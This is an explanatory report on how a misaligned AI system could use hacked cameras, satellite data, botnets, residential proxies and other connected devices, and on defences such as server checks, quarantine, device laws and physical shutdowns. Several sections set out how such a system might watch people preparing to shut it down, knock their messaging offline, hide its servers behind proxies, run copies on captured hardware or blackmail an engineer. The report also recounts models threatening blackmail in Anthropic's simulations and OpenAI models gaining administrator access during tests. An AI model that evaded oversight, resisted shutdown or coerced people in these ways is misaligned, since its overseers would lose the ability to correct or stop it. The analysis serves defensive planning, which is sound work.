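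- **Cities.** Hundreds of American police departments have control rooms that bring together video and other data. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) reports that many now run on AI software such as Axon's Fusus, which lets police watch a whole city from one place.
- **Satellite archives.** In March 2025, Planet announced that it would use Anthropic's model Claude to analyse its images, according to Via Satellite (2025). Planet Labs (2025) told the US government that Claude answers questions about pictures and helps monitor sites, and that AI agents can get at its data through software built for automated access.

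These arrangements differ in how much they let the AI do. Claude interprets pictures for Planet, which doesn't require control over the satellites. Google's assistant can watch and act, but only in a home where someone has turned it on. An owner can also hold back the newest data. For example, Planet Labs (2025) offers researchers with US federal funding its whole archive of 3.7-metre images, with a 30-day delay.

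A misaligned AI system with one of these jobs would have a large advantage over an intruder. It would already have a valid login, and the owner would be paying to process the video. Its requests would look like ordinary work, so someone checking the logs would have to notice that it had looked at a camera for the wrong reason. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky expects companies to use AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable, possibly giving them direct control of robots and weapons. In his scenario, misaligned systems mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity, so their owners would give them access before seeing any reason not to.

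That scenario assumes AI systems can coordinate with one another, which today's permissions make harder. Gemini runs in many homes, but a copy that answers one family's questions should see only the cameras that family has chosen. To follow events across a town, copies in different homes would have to pass information to each other, or one of them would have to get past the checks on Google's servers. Both are conceivable, given that OpenAI's models improvised a message board during their hacking tests and DJI's servers wrongly treated one customer as the owner of 7,000 vacuums. A police control room poses a more immediate problem, because the city has already combined the feeds.

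No AI system is publicly known to have used this kind of access for its own aims. But these deployments are recent, and an owner might struggle to recognise such misuse.

### Comparing the sources

The last column of the table is a judgement based on the cases described so far, because nobody has measured these risks side by side.

| Source | What it covers | Delay | Reliability | Risk of detection |
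|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked cameras | Whatever happens in view | Seconds | Good for movement, poor for intentions | Low for a few cameras, higher for thousands |
| Cameras connected by their owner | The cameras the owner has chosen | Seconds | The same | Low, because the owner expects the access |
| Satellite images | Most of the Earth's land | Hours to days, longer under wartime limits | Good for large objects in clear weather | Low for a customer, higher for an intruder |
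| Bought location data | Phones with certain apps | Months in free samples, less for subscribers | Uneven, with some invented devices | Low |
| Public web pages | What people choose to publish | Minutes to years | Mixed | Very low |
| Email and business records | What people write down | Minutes | Good for plans, unless the writer is lying | Low with permission, higher for an intruder |

Text and location records seem better than sensors in most cases for finding out who people are, where they usually go and what they intend. These records already cover years of activity, while a newly hacked camera provides only what it records from then on, unless the intruder also gets old footage. An AI system that works in an office might already have permission to read the company's email.

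### Where live pictures are hard to replace

Live sensor data adds more when events are moving quickly. Suppose a company discovers that an AI system is misbehaving and sends technicians to disconnect its servers within the hour. A live camera at the entrance would show them arriving. Last month's location data would not show where they are now, and a satellite that photographs the building once a day would probably miss them. Their messages might reveal the plan, but people in an emergency often talk face to face and write things down afterwards.

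Police value live video for a similar reason. Officers told NPR that it lets them look at a dangerous scene before sending anyone in. They may already know the address and the suspect's name but still need to see whether someone is behind the door.

Live pictures would also be useful once people stopped trusting their devices. If the people responding to a rogue AI system left their phones behind and met in a protected room, their email and location data would no longer be useful. A street camera could still show who came and how long they stayed, though not what they decided. Cameras could also help check messages that might be deliberate lies, because staging a convoy of lorries is much harder than sending a false email. But people can stage simpler scenes, as Israel's generals did when they moved their cars before the attack on Iran.

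A government may cut off the internet, as Iran did in 2026, and outsiders could then no longer reach the cameras they had hacked. An AI system that relied on live video to follow what people were doing could lose it just as they began to respond, unless it already had access from inside the same network.

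## What could an AI system do with captured devices besides watch?

A camera facing a blank wall can still be useful to an intruder because it is also a small computer with an internet connection. Most botnet operators wanted only the connection, and an AI system that controlled the same devices could use it too. The connection would help the system considerably with some purposes and hardly at all with others.

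### Knocking services offline

According to The Hacker News (2026), the largest attack reported so far came from Aisuru and Kimwolf in November 2025. It reached 31.4 terabits per second but lasted only 35 seconds, and Cloudflare's systems detected and blocked it automatically. Another campaign from the same source began on 19 December. Its biggest attacks averaged 4 terabits per second and reached 24.

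Peak size is a poor guide to damage, because so much depends on the target. Cloudflare says its network has a capacity of 500 terabits per second, so the record attack amounted to

31.4 ÷ 500 ≈ 6%

of it. Few other networks are that large. In its half-year report, Cloudflare estimates that 100 megabits per second is enough to overwhelm a server or website, and that an attack a thousand times larger can knock most unprotected data centres offline. The devices that attacked OVH in 2016 averaged about 7 megabits per second each, so a few dozen hacked cameras could take down a small organisation's website. Cloudflare sells protection against such attacks, but small websites do fail under floods of this size.

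The length of an outage is harder to establish, even for the best-known attack. Dyn's timeline of 21 October 2016 lists two attacks that lasted three hours and 20 minutes in total. Dark Reading's *DDoS On Dyn Used Malicious TCP, UDP Traffic* (2016) reports that websites had trouble for nearly nine hours. Kephart, in *The DDoS Attack on Dyn's DNS Infrastructure*, describes 18 hours of disruption, based on measurements by the monitoring company ThousandEyes. At the worst point, about 75% of ThousandEyes' test locations got no answer from Dyn. The three durations measure different things, and a service can keep failing after an attack stops. Part of the load on Dyn came from legitimate servers repeating queries that had gone unanswered.

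The encrypted messaging service Threema had a similar experience in August 2026. SC Media's *Encrypted messaging provider Threema hit by large-scale DDoS attacks* (2026) reports that the service was down from 7:30 to 11:30 on a Tuesday evening, failed intermittently the next morning, and was back to normal by 12:23 p.m., almost 17 hours after the outage began. The attackers also targeted the company that houses Threema's servers, and they kept changing the sources and pattern of the traffic, which made it harder to filter. They didn't gain access to any messages.

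An attacker can also hit the same target again. Kovacs (2026), in *Canonical Websites Disrupted in Second DDoS Attack This Year*, reports that an October attack disrupted the main websites of Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, months after a larger attack. Some attacks also last longer than those by the record-breaking botnets. TechRadar describes an attack on a betting company in early 2026 that peaked at more than 2 terabits per second and lasted more than 40 minutes, with 11 separate spikes.

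Still, most attacks are brief. Of those that Cloudflare blocked in the third quarter of 2026, 96% ended in under ten minutes. A flood doesn't destroy data or equipment, and the service recovers once the attacker stops or the defenders filter the traffic. This kind of disruption would be most useful to a misaligned AI system when timed to a critical moment. If the people trying to shut it down relied on one messaging service, keeping that service offline for an evening might help it a great deal.

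The attack would also reveal which devices had been captured. Every camera that joins a flood sends traffic directly to the victim, and victims of Mirai gave the attacking addresses to researchers. An AI system that used its cameras this way would risk losing the ability to watch through them.

### Hiding behind other people's homes

Residential proxies, by contrast, are most useful when nobody notices them. Suppose an intruder breaks into a company in another country by sending traffic through a TV box in a home in a third. The company's records show the home's internet address. Police ask the internet provider who lives there and find a family that knows nothing about the break-in. To get further, they need the box itself or the proxy company's records, which may be abroad or may not exist. By then the intruder may be using a device in another home.

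Blocking the IP address of a home device used as a proxy doesn't help much, since it also blocks the family that owns the device, and a large proxy network has millions of other addresses. *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists residential proxies among the causes of more sophisticated denial-of-service attacks.

Spies also use residential proxies. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that hackers working for Russian foreign intelligence had read some of its senior leaders' email and used these proxies to hide their connections. The addresses changed so often that lists of known bad ones were nearly useless for detecting the intruders. Microsoft still identified the group from other traces. An intruder's methods, mistakes and payments can reveal who is responsible even when a proxy hides where the traffic comes from.

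An AI system could also use captured devices as proxies to help hide the computers it runs on. If it ran on its developer's own servers, the developer could see the traffic leaving them even when it was routed through a proxy. Proxies would help much more if a copy of the system were running on a stolen or rented server, because the organisations it attacked couldn't easily trace the traffic back there. The server's owner might still notice the copy's computing activity or electricity use.

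Captured household devices would probably be most useful to a misaligned AI system for concealment. This takes only a few devices at a time and very little bandwidth, and criminals already sell it as a service, so the system might not need to hack anything if it could pay.

### Steinhardt's botnet arithmetic

In Steinhardt's scenario, the AI system breaks into other people's machines to run thousands of copies of itself. Judging by the figures in his appendix, a botnet would probably be a bad place to run them.

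He assumed that the model would need at most 10¹⁴ calculations to produce one token, and that a person thinks at about four tokens per second. One copy running at human speed would then need 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. A total of 10¹⁸ per second would be enough for

10¹⁸ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2,500 copies.

This works if the processors sit side by side in a data centre. Most household computers are too small to hold even one copy, so several would have to share each copy and constantly exchange intermediate results over home internet connections. Engineers whom Steinhardt consulted thought this would waste about 99.9% of the computing power, which would raise the requirement to 10²¹ calculations per second. One added that each copy might take a second or more to produce a token.

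Steinhardt then estimated what a very large botnet of ordinary computers could supply. He assumed ten million machines, each capable of 3 billion calculations per second, with the intruder using a tenth of that:

10,000,000 × 0.1 × (3 × 10⁹) = 3 × 10¹⁵ per second.

That is more than 300,000 times too little. He also tried a more generous case, in which 30% of the machines have an AI chip that performs 30 trillion calculations per second. This raises the total to 9 × 10¹⁹, which is still 11 times too little. He thought a bigger botnet, smaller specialised copies or better software might close the gap, but considered data centres a more likely route.

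Cameras would be far worse than computers at running an AI model, because they have so little memory. If a model needed 10¹⁴ calculations per token and used all its parameters (the numbers it learns in training) for every token, it would have roughly 50 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 50 terabytes. If every camera had 100 megabytes to spare, a single copy would need 500,000 cameras, equivalent to most of the Mirai botnet at its peak.

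Some of Steinhardt's assumptions have changed since 2023:

- **Models need fewer calculations.** Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. That works out at about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ calculations per token, over 1,300 times fewer than Steinhardt allowed. With his other settings unchanged, 2,500 copies would still need about 250 times more computing power than his ten million ordinary machines could supply. A botnet of computers with AI chips would have enough on paper, but DeepSeek-V3 is far less capable than the system he imagined.
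- **Models write more before they answer.** Many now produce thousands of tokens of reasoning for one difficult problem, so four tokens per second no longer buys anything like a person's pace of work. This pushes the requirement back up.
- **Data centres have grown.** Steinhardt's example was CoreWeave, a cloud company that had at least 3,500 of Nvidia's H100 processors when he wrote. It reported more than 250,000 graphics processors at the end of 2024. If each matched an H100, 10¹⁸ calculations per second would take only about 0.4% of them.

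Steinhardt doubted that a system could take over its own developer's servers unnoticed, because companies guard them closely. His view looks less certain now that OpenAI's models have gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters during a test. An AI system short of computing power would gain much more from a small part of one data centre than from every camera in a botnet.

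### Appliances and the power grid

In Steinhardt's story, the system also disrupts power grids by hacking them. Two research teams have disagreed about whether an intruder could disrupt a grid by controlling household appliances instead of the grid's own equipment.

Electricity supply and demand must balance from moment to moment. Air conditioners and heaters use a lot of power, and many now connect to the internet. Soltan, Mittal and Poor argued in *BlackIoT* (2018) that someone who controlled enough of them could upset the balance by switching them on or off at the same time. In their simulations, this could cause local power cuts and, in the worst cases, large-scale blackouts.

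*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) replied with a more detailed simulation of a large regional grid in North America, including the equipment that automatically protects it when something goes wrong. An attack could still split the grid into parts or make operators cut off some customers to protect the rest, but the protections prevented a complete blackout in a wide variety of attacks.

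The reply is more convincing about how bad the outcome would be, because grids do have these protections and a simulation that represents them only roughly will exaggerate the damage. The danger is still real, since even a controlled power cut leaves people without electricity. Both studies are simulations, and the later one covers a single large grid. No attack of this kind is publicly known.

The botnets in the published cases would be no use for disrupting a power grid, because cameras, routers and TV boxes draw so little power that switching them all off together would hardly affect it. An intruder would need devices that draw far more power, concentrated in one region.

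### Cutting and faking the picture

An intruder who controls a camera can also stop its owner from seeing through it. In January 2017, eight days before Donald Trump's first inauguration, police in Washington, D.C., found that ransomware had disabled 123 of the 187 recorders for their street cameras. The police couldn't record from those cameras for about three days. American prosecutors later charged two Romanians, who had been using the police computers to send ransomware to other people. The city paid no ransom, and investigators found no evidence that the outage had put anyone in danger.

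Intruders once disabled most of a capital city's police cameras just before a major event, apparently without planning to. The police noticed, as most owners would if their screens went dark. Someone who wants to get past a guard unseen would do better to show the guard a false picture that looks normal.

The best-documented case of falsifying sensor data involved sensors other than cameras. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, recorded the plant's normal readings and played them back while it interfered with the machines, so operators saw nothing wrong. Its creators, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, needed detailed knowledge of the plant to do this.

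For video, the evidence comes mainly from demonstrations. In 2019, researchers at the security company Forescout showed that they could replace a camera's live picture with earlier footage. Reliable reports of anyone doing this during a real break-in are hard to find, perhaps because it rarely happens or because good fakes go unnoticed. A guard could spot a looped recording by noticing that the light doesn't match the time of day, or by looking out of the window. As with satellite images, an independent second view can expose the fake, unless the intruder controls that view too. An intruder on a fleet platform might control both, because a site's cameras often all come from one company.

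AI-generated video could remove some of these weaknesses by matching the weather and time of day, but it would still have to agree with everything else people at the site could see.

### Blackmail

Hackers have used private cameras to threaten people. According to the FTC's 2023 complaint against Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, hackers got into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers. Some used the cameras' speakers to shout racist abuse at children, and one threatened a family with physical harm unless they paid a ransom.

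Selling footage seems to be a more common way to make money than blackmail. In late 2025, South Korean police announced the arrest of four people suspected of hacking more than 120,000 cameras in homes and businesses. Two of them had allegedly sold sexual videos from the footage to a foreign website. Blackmail takes more work because the blackmailer has to find something the victim would pay to hide, identify the victim and make a credible threat. It also alerts the victim to the hacked camera.

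An AI system could search captured devices for blackmail material faster than a person could, and it might use what it found to demand something other than money. In simulations Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several developers played an assistant at a fictional company and learned from company email that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Many threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and it found no sign of such blackmail in real use.

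Those models got their secret from email, which is also where a real AI system would be most likely to find one. A camera adds leverage only over people who do something compromising in front of it. That might be enough if the camera were in the home of the right person, such as an engineer who could give the system access to a data centre. But the engineer could also report the threat, which would expose both the hacked camera and the system's intentions.

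### Could people simply switch everything off?

If a misaligned AI system controlled devices in millions of homes, an obvious response might be to shut down the internet. Vermeer (2025) examines this option for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice about an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe.

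Vermeer concludes that a global shutdown of the internet would be extremely difficult and probably incomplete. The internet has few central points of failure, and companies and governments in many countries control its parts. A capable AI system might also keep communicating by routes that people couldn't easily use. The shutdown would disrupt banking, emergency services and much else that people depend on. Even if it worked, it would only contain the AI system. People would still have to organise finding and removing every copy without the internet.

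An internet shutdown would disrupt captured devices more than the computers running the AI system. A camera without a connection can't send pictures, help flood a target with traffic or relay anyone's data. But manufacturers couldn't send it fixes either, so many devices would still be vulnerable when the connection came back.

Vermeer's other two options also have serious problems. Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground, but the effect is very uncertain and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack. Specialised AI programs could hunt down the rogue system's copies, but nobody has shown that this would work, and people might lose control of these programs too. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, which makes prevention and advance planning more important.

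These conclusions apply only to the most extreme case. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks are probably essential to any wider strategy. Gruetzemacher also separates accidental loss of control, which automatic circuit breakers might stop, from adversarial cases, in which responders would need to escalate step by step. Somani, Friedman and colleagues warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

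Another RAND study, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), looked at how officials might react. Four groups, about 50 people in all, played the US president's senior national security advisers. Roughly a third of the players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. In the opening scenario, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

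The participants' decisions depended heavily on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China was behind the attack, but wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly if it was a rogue AI system. They could hardly do both, so concealment looks more dangerous here than in an ordinary criminal case. An AI system that sent its attacks through homes in a rival country might delay the right response or provoke the wrong one, although investigators know that attackers use proxies and wouldn't rely on IP addresses alone.

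Participants thought some steps were worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They were much less confident about connected devices. They wanted to shut down only the dangerous ones, but thought the government's ability to do this was poor. It would need to know which devices were in use and get help from their manufacturers or operators, some of them abroad.

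The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because Smith and colleagues wrote the scenario and decided in advance that the AI agents would succeed. It is better evidence that experienced people would lack the tools they'd want. Some participants suggested building shutdown switches into the devices, perhaps as physical parts that would still work if an intruder controlled the software. Others worried about security and civil rights. If a government could remotely turn off every robot of a certain make, attackers would have a reason to steal that ability.

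## Which protective measures matter most?

The officials in RAND's exercise wanted to shut down dangerous devices but doubted that the government could do it. Measures put in place before an incident would leave them less to improvise. To decide which measures deserve money and effort first, it helps to ask how many devices one action protects, how good the evidence for the measure is, and whether it would hold against an attacker who can find new flaws. Ordinary security advice mostly ignores the last question, but it matters here because AI models have become much better at finding such flaws.

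### Checks on the manufacturer's servers

Fixing a fleet platform, like DJI's, protects more devices than almost any other measure. The server has to check whether an account is allowed to view a particular camera, and a company can test this automatically by using one test account to request another's video.

Verkada's intruder would have passed such a check, because the stolen support account had permission to view all 150,000 cameras. A company can limit the damage from a stolen account by giving support staff access to one customer's cameras at a time, for about an hour, after the customer agrees.

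An attacker who finds a new flaw in the server may get around both protections. End-to-end encryption can help even then, because the camera scrambles its video with a key that only the owner's devices hold, and the server stores recordings it can't read. Apple's system for home cameras works this way, and Amazon's Ring offers it as an option. Ring customers who turn it on lose several features, such as video search, because the server can't read their recordings. The manufacturer still writes the camera's software, so an intruder who could send out a false update might copy the video before the camera encrypts it.

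### Passwords, exposure and separate networks

Unique passwords would have prevented most of Operation CameraSwarm, where guessing accounted for roughly 85% of the compromised devices.

Fewer new products seem to come with default passwords. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), a study of security advice for household devices, cites a survey of 270 products. The surveyors obtained the manufacturer's documentation for 170 of them, and only 4.7% of those (about eight) had a default password. Smart TVs were the worst category. The one camera among the six devices in the study's own sample had no preset password. The 100 products without documentation could easily be worse, since a company that publishes no manual may also be careless about security.

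Keeping a device off the open internet protects it better than a unique password does, because an attacker can't use a new flaw on a camera it can't contact. A password doesn't help if the flaw lets the attacker skip the login. An internet provider that supplies its customers' routers could block incoming connections for all of them with one default setting. The setting would also have to cover IPv6, the newer addressing system, where Rye and colleagues found millions of reachable addresses inside homes. Owners could still watch their cameras through the manufacturer's servers, which makes the checks on those servers more important.

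Kimwolf got past home routers by starting from a device already on the home network. Many routers can limit this with a guest network that stops the devices on it from contacting one another, so an infected TV box there couldn't reach a camera in the same home. Nobody seems to have measured how much this reduces infections in real homes, and few families will set it up unless the router does it automatically.

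Network separation offers less protection against a skilled attacker. Tehran's cameras were probably on a closed network, and OpenAI's models got through every layer of AISI's hardest test network. Separation may still help a company whose staff monitor its network, because they have more chances to notice an intruder who needs several steps to get in.

### Updates and the end of support

Attackers now react to a published flaw faster than most owners do. *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers* (Constantin, 2026) describes JDY, a botnet linked to the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon, which starts looking for vulnerable devices within hours of a flaw's disclosure. An owner who installs updates once a month is weeks too late. Automatic updates close much of that gap and can work on a very large scale, as Deutsche Telekom showed when it sent its routers a fix in 2016.

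Updates can repair only the flaws the manufacturer knows about, and they stop when the company ends support, often long before the device breaks. *Am I Infected?* (2025) reports on a Japanese service that lets people check their home networks for risky devices. It identified 42 models that no longer had support, all sold between 2007 and 2016. Five were Panasonic web cameras, the newest from 2012.

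People who learned that their device was no longer supported often dealt with the problem, but those warned that their device still offered an old type of remote login seldom did. One likely reason is that "your camera is too old" is easier to understand than a warning about a login service. Both groups had chosen to check their networks, though, so they were probably more willing to act than most owners.

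Some retired devices can still be used without an internet connection. A camera can record to a memory card, for example, and a robot vacuum can clean a floor. Manufacturers could design their products to keep working offline and tell buyers from the start when updates will end.

### A trial of quarantining infected homes

Security researchers can often see the address of an infected device, but they need the internet provider to identify its owner. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) estimated that over 87% of the addresses with Mirai infections belonged to home broadband networks. They then worked with a European provider to find out what helps owners remove the infections.

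The provider quarantined infected customers, allowing them to reach only 41 approved domains for things like webmail, online banking and security tools. Any other page led to a notice that explained the infection and how to remove it. Customers could restore their connection by filling in a form about what they had done to remove the infection, but lost this option after two quarantines within 30 days.

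In the main experiment, which ran from November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, an email with the same advice, or no notice for 14 days. They checked for infections using data from decoy systems, a network telescope and a daily list of infected addresses. An infected device could disappear from this data without having been cleaned, so they watched for another 21 days and treated any customer who reappeared as still infected.

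| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The emails had no measurable effect. Quarantine raised the share of clean homes by 18 percentage points, so the provider had to quarantine five or six homes for each extra home that became clean. The groups were small, but if quarantine had no effect, a difference this large in how quickly homes became clean would appear only about 4% of the time. In an earlier group of 97 quarantined customers, who weren't randomly assigned, a similar share of homes (88%) became clean.

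Surprisingly, many homes recovered without any notice. Restarting a device removed Mirai, which probably explains part of this. But when the researchers infected real devices in a laboratory and then cleaned them, the devices were reinfected within minutes. Only five of the 97 earlier customers showed signs of reinfection over the next five months, and Çetin and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Many customers had misunderstood the problem and run antivirus software on a computer to clean a different device.

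Recovery rates may well be lower today. SC Media's *New Tengu botnet uses hardware watchdog for advanced persistence* (2026) describes a descendant of Mirai that can reload itself after a restart and interferes with attempts to shut the device down. Just unplugging an infected camera for a minute might not remove it. Nobody has published how many devices it has infected.

Quarantine also depends on knowing which homes have infected devices. The provider acted on a daily list that contained only about a tenth of the infected addresses visible to the network telescope. Better lists now exist, such as Cloudflare's free feed for service providers of addresses that take part in attacks, which over 800 networks have signed up for. But a hacked camera that only sent its pictures to an intruder probably wouldn't be on any list.

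Providers have little financial reason to do more. They pay for the support calls when a customer loses internet access, while most of the benefit goes to companies that the botnet would have attacked. *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (2022) raises the same concern about providers in Japan's NOTICE project, based on the country's earlier clean-up campaigns.

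### What the takedowns achieved

Seizing control servers can cut an operator off from millions of devices at once. In July 2026, the FBI and Google acted against NetNut, a company that sold access to residential proxies (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*). According to The News International's *Google disrupts proxy network used by hackers for malware operations* (2026), over 2 million smart TVs and streaming devices had been hijacked.

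Botnet operators have learned to prepare for takedowns. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that a new version of Kimwolf was already running in February, a month before police seized the older servers. Devices infected with the new version find their control server through a record on the Ethereum blockchain. Thousands of computers store copies of that record, so a court can't remove it by ordering one company to delete it. The researchers don't know whether the original developers made this version.

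Older botnets have come back too. In early 2024, American authorities disrupted a network of routers infected with Moobot, which had been used by the same Russian military unit that targeted cameras near Ukraine. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) describes a server with Moobot's code and records of new attacks. The original Mirai family is also still very active. In August 2026 alone, Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it classified as Mirai, about a fifth of all the network-flood traffic it blocked that quarter.

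Closing the route into the devices may have more lasting effects. After Synthient published how Kimwolf reached other devices through residential proxies, dozens of proxy companies repaired their networks. Krebs (2026) reports in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that this helped break the botnet into much smaller pieces, whose attacks network operators could handle more easily. The March seizure makes it hard to say how much of the change came from these repairs. Still, a few dozen companies protected devices in a very large number of homes, including many whose owners had never heard of these companies.

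### Device laws in December 2026

Britain's law on the security of consumer connected devices has been in force since 29 April 2024. *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, a study for the UK's technology department, calls it the first of its kind in the world. According to the government's guidance page, *Regulations*, the law bans universal default and easily guessable passwords. Manufacturers must also publish how to report a security problem and the minimum period for which they will provide updates.

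The law doesn't set a minimum support period, so a company could comply by promising a very short one. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure* reports criticism that the law adopts only three of 13 recommended practices. The consumer group Which? wants minimum support periods for different types of product and rules for online marketplaces. InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* explains that manufacturers declare their own compliance without an outside test. However, the regulator can order a recall. Australia introduced mandatory standards for smart devices on 4 March 2026, according to MinterEllison's *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices*.

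The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further, but most of it doesn't apply yet:

- **10 December 2024:** The act entered into force.
- **11 September 2026:** Manufacturers had to begin reporting flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours.
- **11 December 2027:** The main security requirements will apply to new products.

From the last date, manufacturers will have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be used for less time, and install them automatically by default where this suits the product. The act also requires a secure default configuration and protection against unauthorised access, though, as *Am I Just Dumb?* points out, it doesn't specifically mention default passwords. Until these requirements apply, a separate EU rule, which has applied since August 2025, sets basic security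 requirements for internet-connected radio equipment, including most wireless cameras.

The act also covers servers that a manufacturer runs if the product needs them to work, so it would apply to a failure like DJI's. Britain's three requirements don't cover who may access a device through a company's servers, so a camera could meet all three and still show one customer's video to another.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for consumer devices. California has required since 2020 that a connected device either have a unique password or make the owner create a new login before first use. The Federal Communications Commission created a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, in 2024. The programme's lead administrator, UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025, before any products carried the label. A June 2025 executive order directed agencies to work towards requiring the label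 on consumer devices that the government buys from 4 January 2027.

American equipment rules focus more on who made a device. In November 2022, the FCC stopped approving new equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It also stopped approving Dahua and Hikvision cameras until the companies could show that the cameras wouldn't be sold for uses such as guarding government buildings or critical infrastructure. These rules may reduce the risk that a foreign government gets access through a manufacturer, but they don't make an approved American camera harder to hack, and they left already installed cameras in place.

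### Do manufacturers comply?

Vigilance Security Magazine's *SafeShark exposes alarming non compliance rates in connected consumer devices* reports that 92 of 124 products failed to meet Britain's requirements. SafeShark sells compliance testing, so it benefits from a high failure rate. The failures the article describes in detail concern information missing from websites. Only 41% of manufacturers' websites explained how to report a flaw, and only a quarter of product websites gave the end date for support. This is evidence that buyers often can't find out how long a camera will get updates, but it doesn't show that most of the products had default passwords.

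There is also no good evidence that the law has reduced the number of infected devices in Britain. The products most likely to cause trouble may come from companies that ignore it. The Hacker News reports that TrendAI found about 26,000 to 42,000 devices infected with Videostrong's backdoor in each of five countries, including the UK. Some of those devices may predate the law, but a company willing to sell criminals access to its customers' homes would presumably also sign a false declaration.

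A law about new products changes the stock of devices slowly. Suppose cameras last ten years and owners replace a tenth of them each year. Five years after a law takes effect,

1 − 5 ÷ 10 = 50%

of the cameras in use would still be from before it. For the main part of the Cyber Resilience Act, that would be December 2032. The ten-year life is an assumption, but the unsupported Panasonic cameras in Japan had lasted longer, and most of the devices with guessable logins that NICT detects are old too. Internet providers, trade-in schemes and city authorities could probably reduce the risk from old devices sooner than product laws can.

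### Physical and mathematical limits

Passwords, updates and server checks all rely on software that an attacker might get around. Gruetzemacher argues that defenders should also plan for an attacker far more capable than they are. He writes that "we do not need to outsmart a superintelligent system" if the defences rely on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can remove.

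He gives two examples. A hardware check that no software could override could stop robots from working unless computers under human control regularly renewed their permission. Power stations could have a manual shutdown that a hacker couldn't block, and restarting them would require two people to prove their identity in person. An attacker facing such defences would have to use methods more likely to fail or be discovered, such as persuading an employee.

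Gruetzemacher acknowledges that both examples need much more technical detail and that it isn't clear which organisation could manage the work. He also assumes that systems considered secure today would resist a superintelligent attacker, an assumption nobody can test. The same approach is easier to apply to a camera than to a power station, though his examples don't include cameras.

**Physical covers and switches.** A shutter over a lens blocks the view even if an intruder controls the camera's software. An indicator light is less reliable. In 2013, researchers at Johns Hopkins University showed that software could turn on the camera in some older MacBooks without turning on its light. Microphones need a different solution because a plastic cover doesn't block sound well. Apple's current laptops physically disconnect the microphone when someone closes the lid, so even an intruder with complete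 control of the software can't record. A covered camera can't help protect a building, so shutters suit meeting rooms and bedrooms much better than car parks.

**Fewer sensors.** The owner of a sensitive site, such as a data centre, can remove cameras that add little to its security and point others at the door instead of the road where staff park. This would have made it harder to learn the routines of Khamenei's guards, if the accounts of that operation are right. But the owner can't remove a neighbour's doorbell camera or the city's traffic cameras. Governments have more power. Ukraine, for example, has blocked cameras, though nobody has published how many attacks this prevented.

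**Deleting recordings sooner** leaves less for an intruder to steal. If someone has access to a camera for one day and the system keeps 30 days of video, they get about 31 days of footage. If it keeps three days, they get about four, which is too little to establish most people's routines. Police and insurers sometimes need older recordings, so an owner could keep clips of known incidents and delete the rest. Short storage offers little protection against an intruder who stays for months and makes copies.

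**Protected rooms.** People responding to a rogue AI system need somewhere to talk where nothing can record them. Government offices that handle secrets already make visitors leave their phones outside, and a company could do the same with a room that has no cameras, smart speakers or video-conferencing equipment. Using such a room slows communication with anyone outside it. It works best if the organisation has chosen the room and agreed on the procedure before an emergency.

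### Encryption and signed images

A mathematical limit can protect data that people can't lock in a room. A modern encryption key often has 128 binary digits, which gives 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possibilities. If an attacker could try 10¹⁸ keys every second, trying all of them would take

3.4 × 10³⁸ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds,

or more than 10 trillion years. Mirai needed only 62 username and password combinations. The calculation assumes that the attacker has no better method than guessing. Someone might steal the key, exploit a flaw in the program that uses it or discover a mathematical shortcut, so this protection is less certain than a cover over a lens.

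The same kind of mathematics can show whether someone has altered a picture. A satellite or camera uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature from the image file. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and changing a single pixel makes the check fail. If a satellite signs its own images, a customer can detect tampering at any later stage. But if the company's archive signs them just before delivery, an intruder in the archive could alter an image before it is signed, and it would still get a valid signature.

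A signature doesn't prove that a picture is true. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that he or she could get one of its cameras to sign an image it hadn't properly taken, without breaking the cryptography. A signature also can't reveal that people staged the scene, so the comparisons between independent satellite operators that journalists used in 2026 would still be needed.

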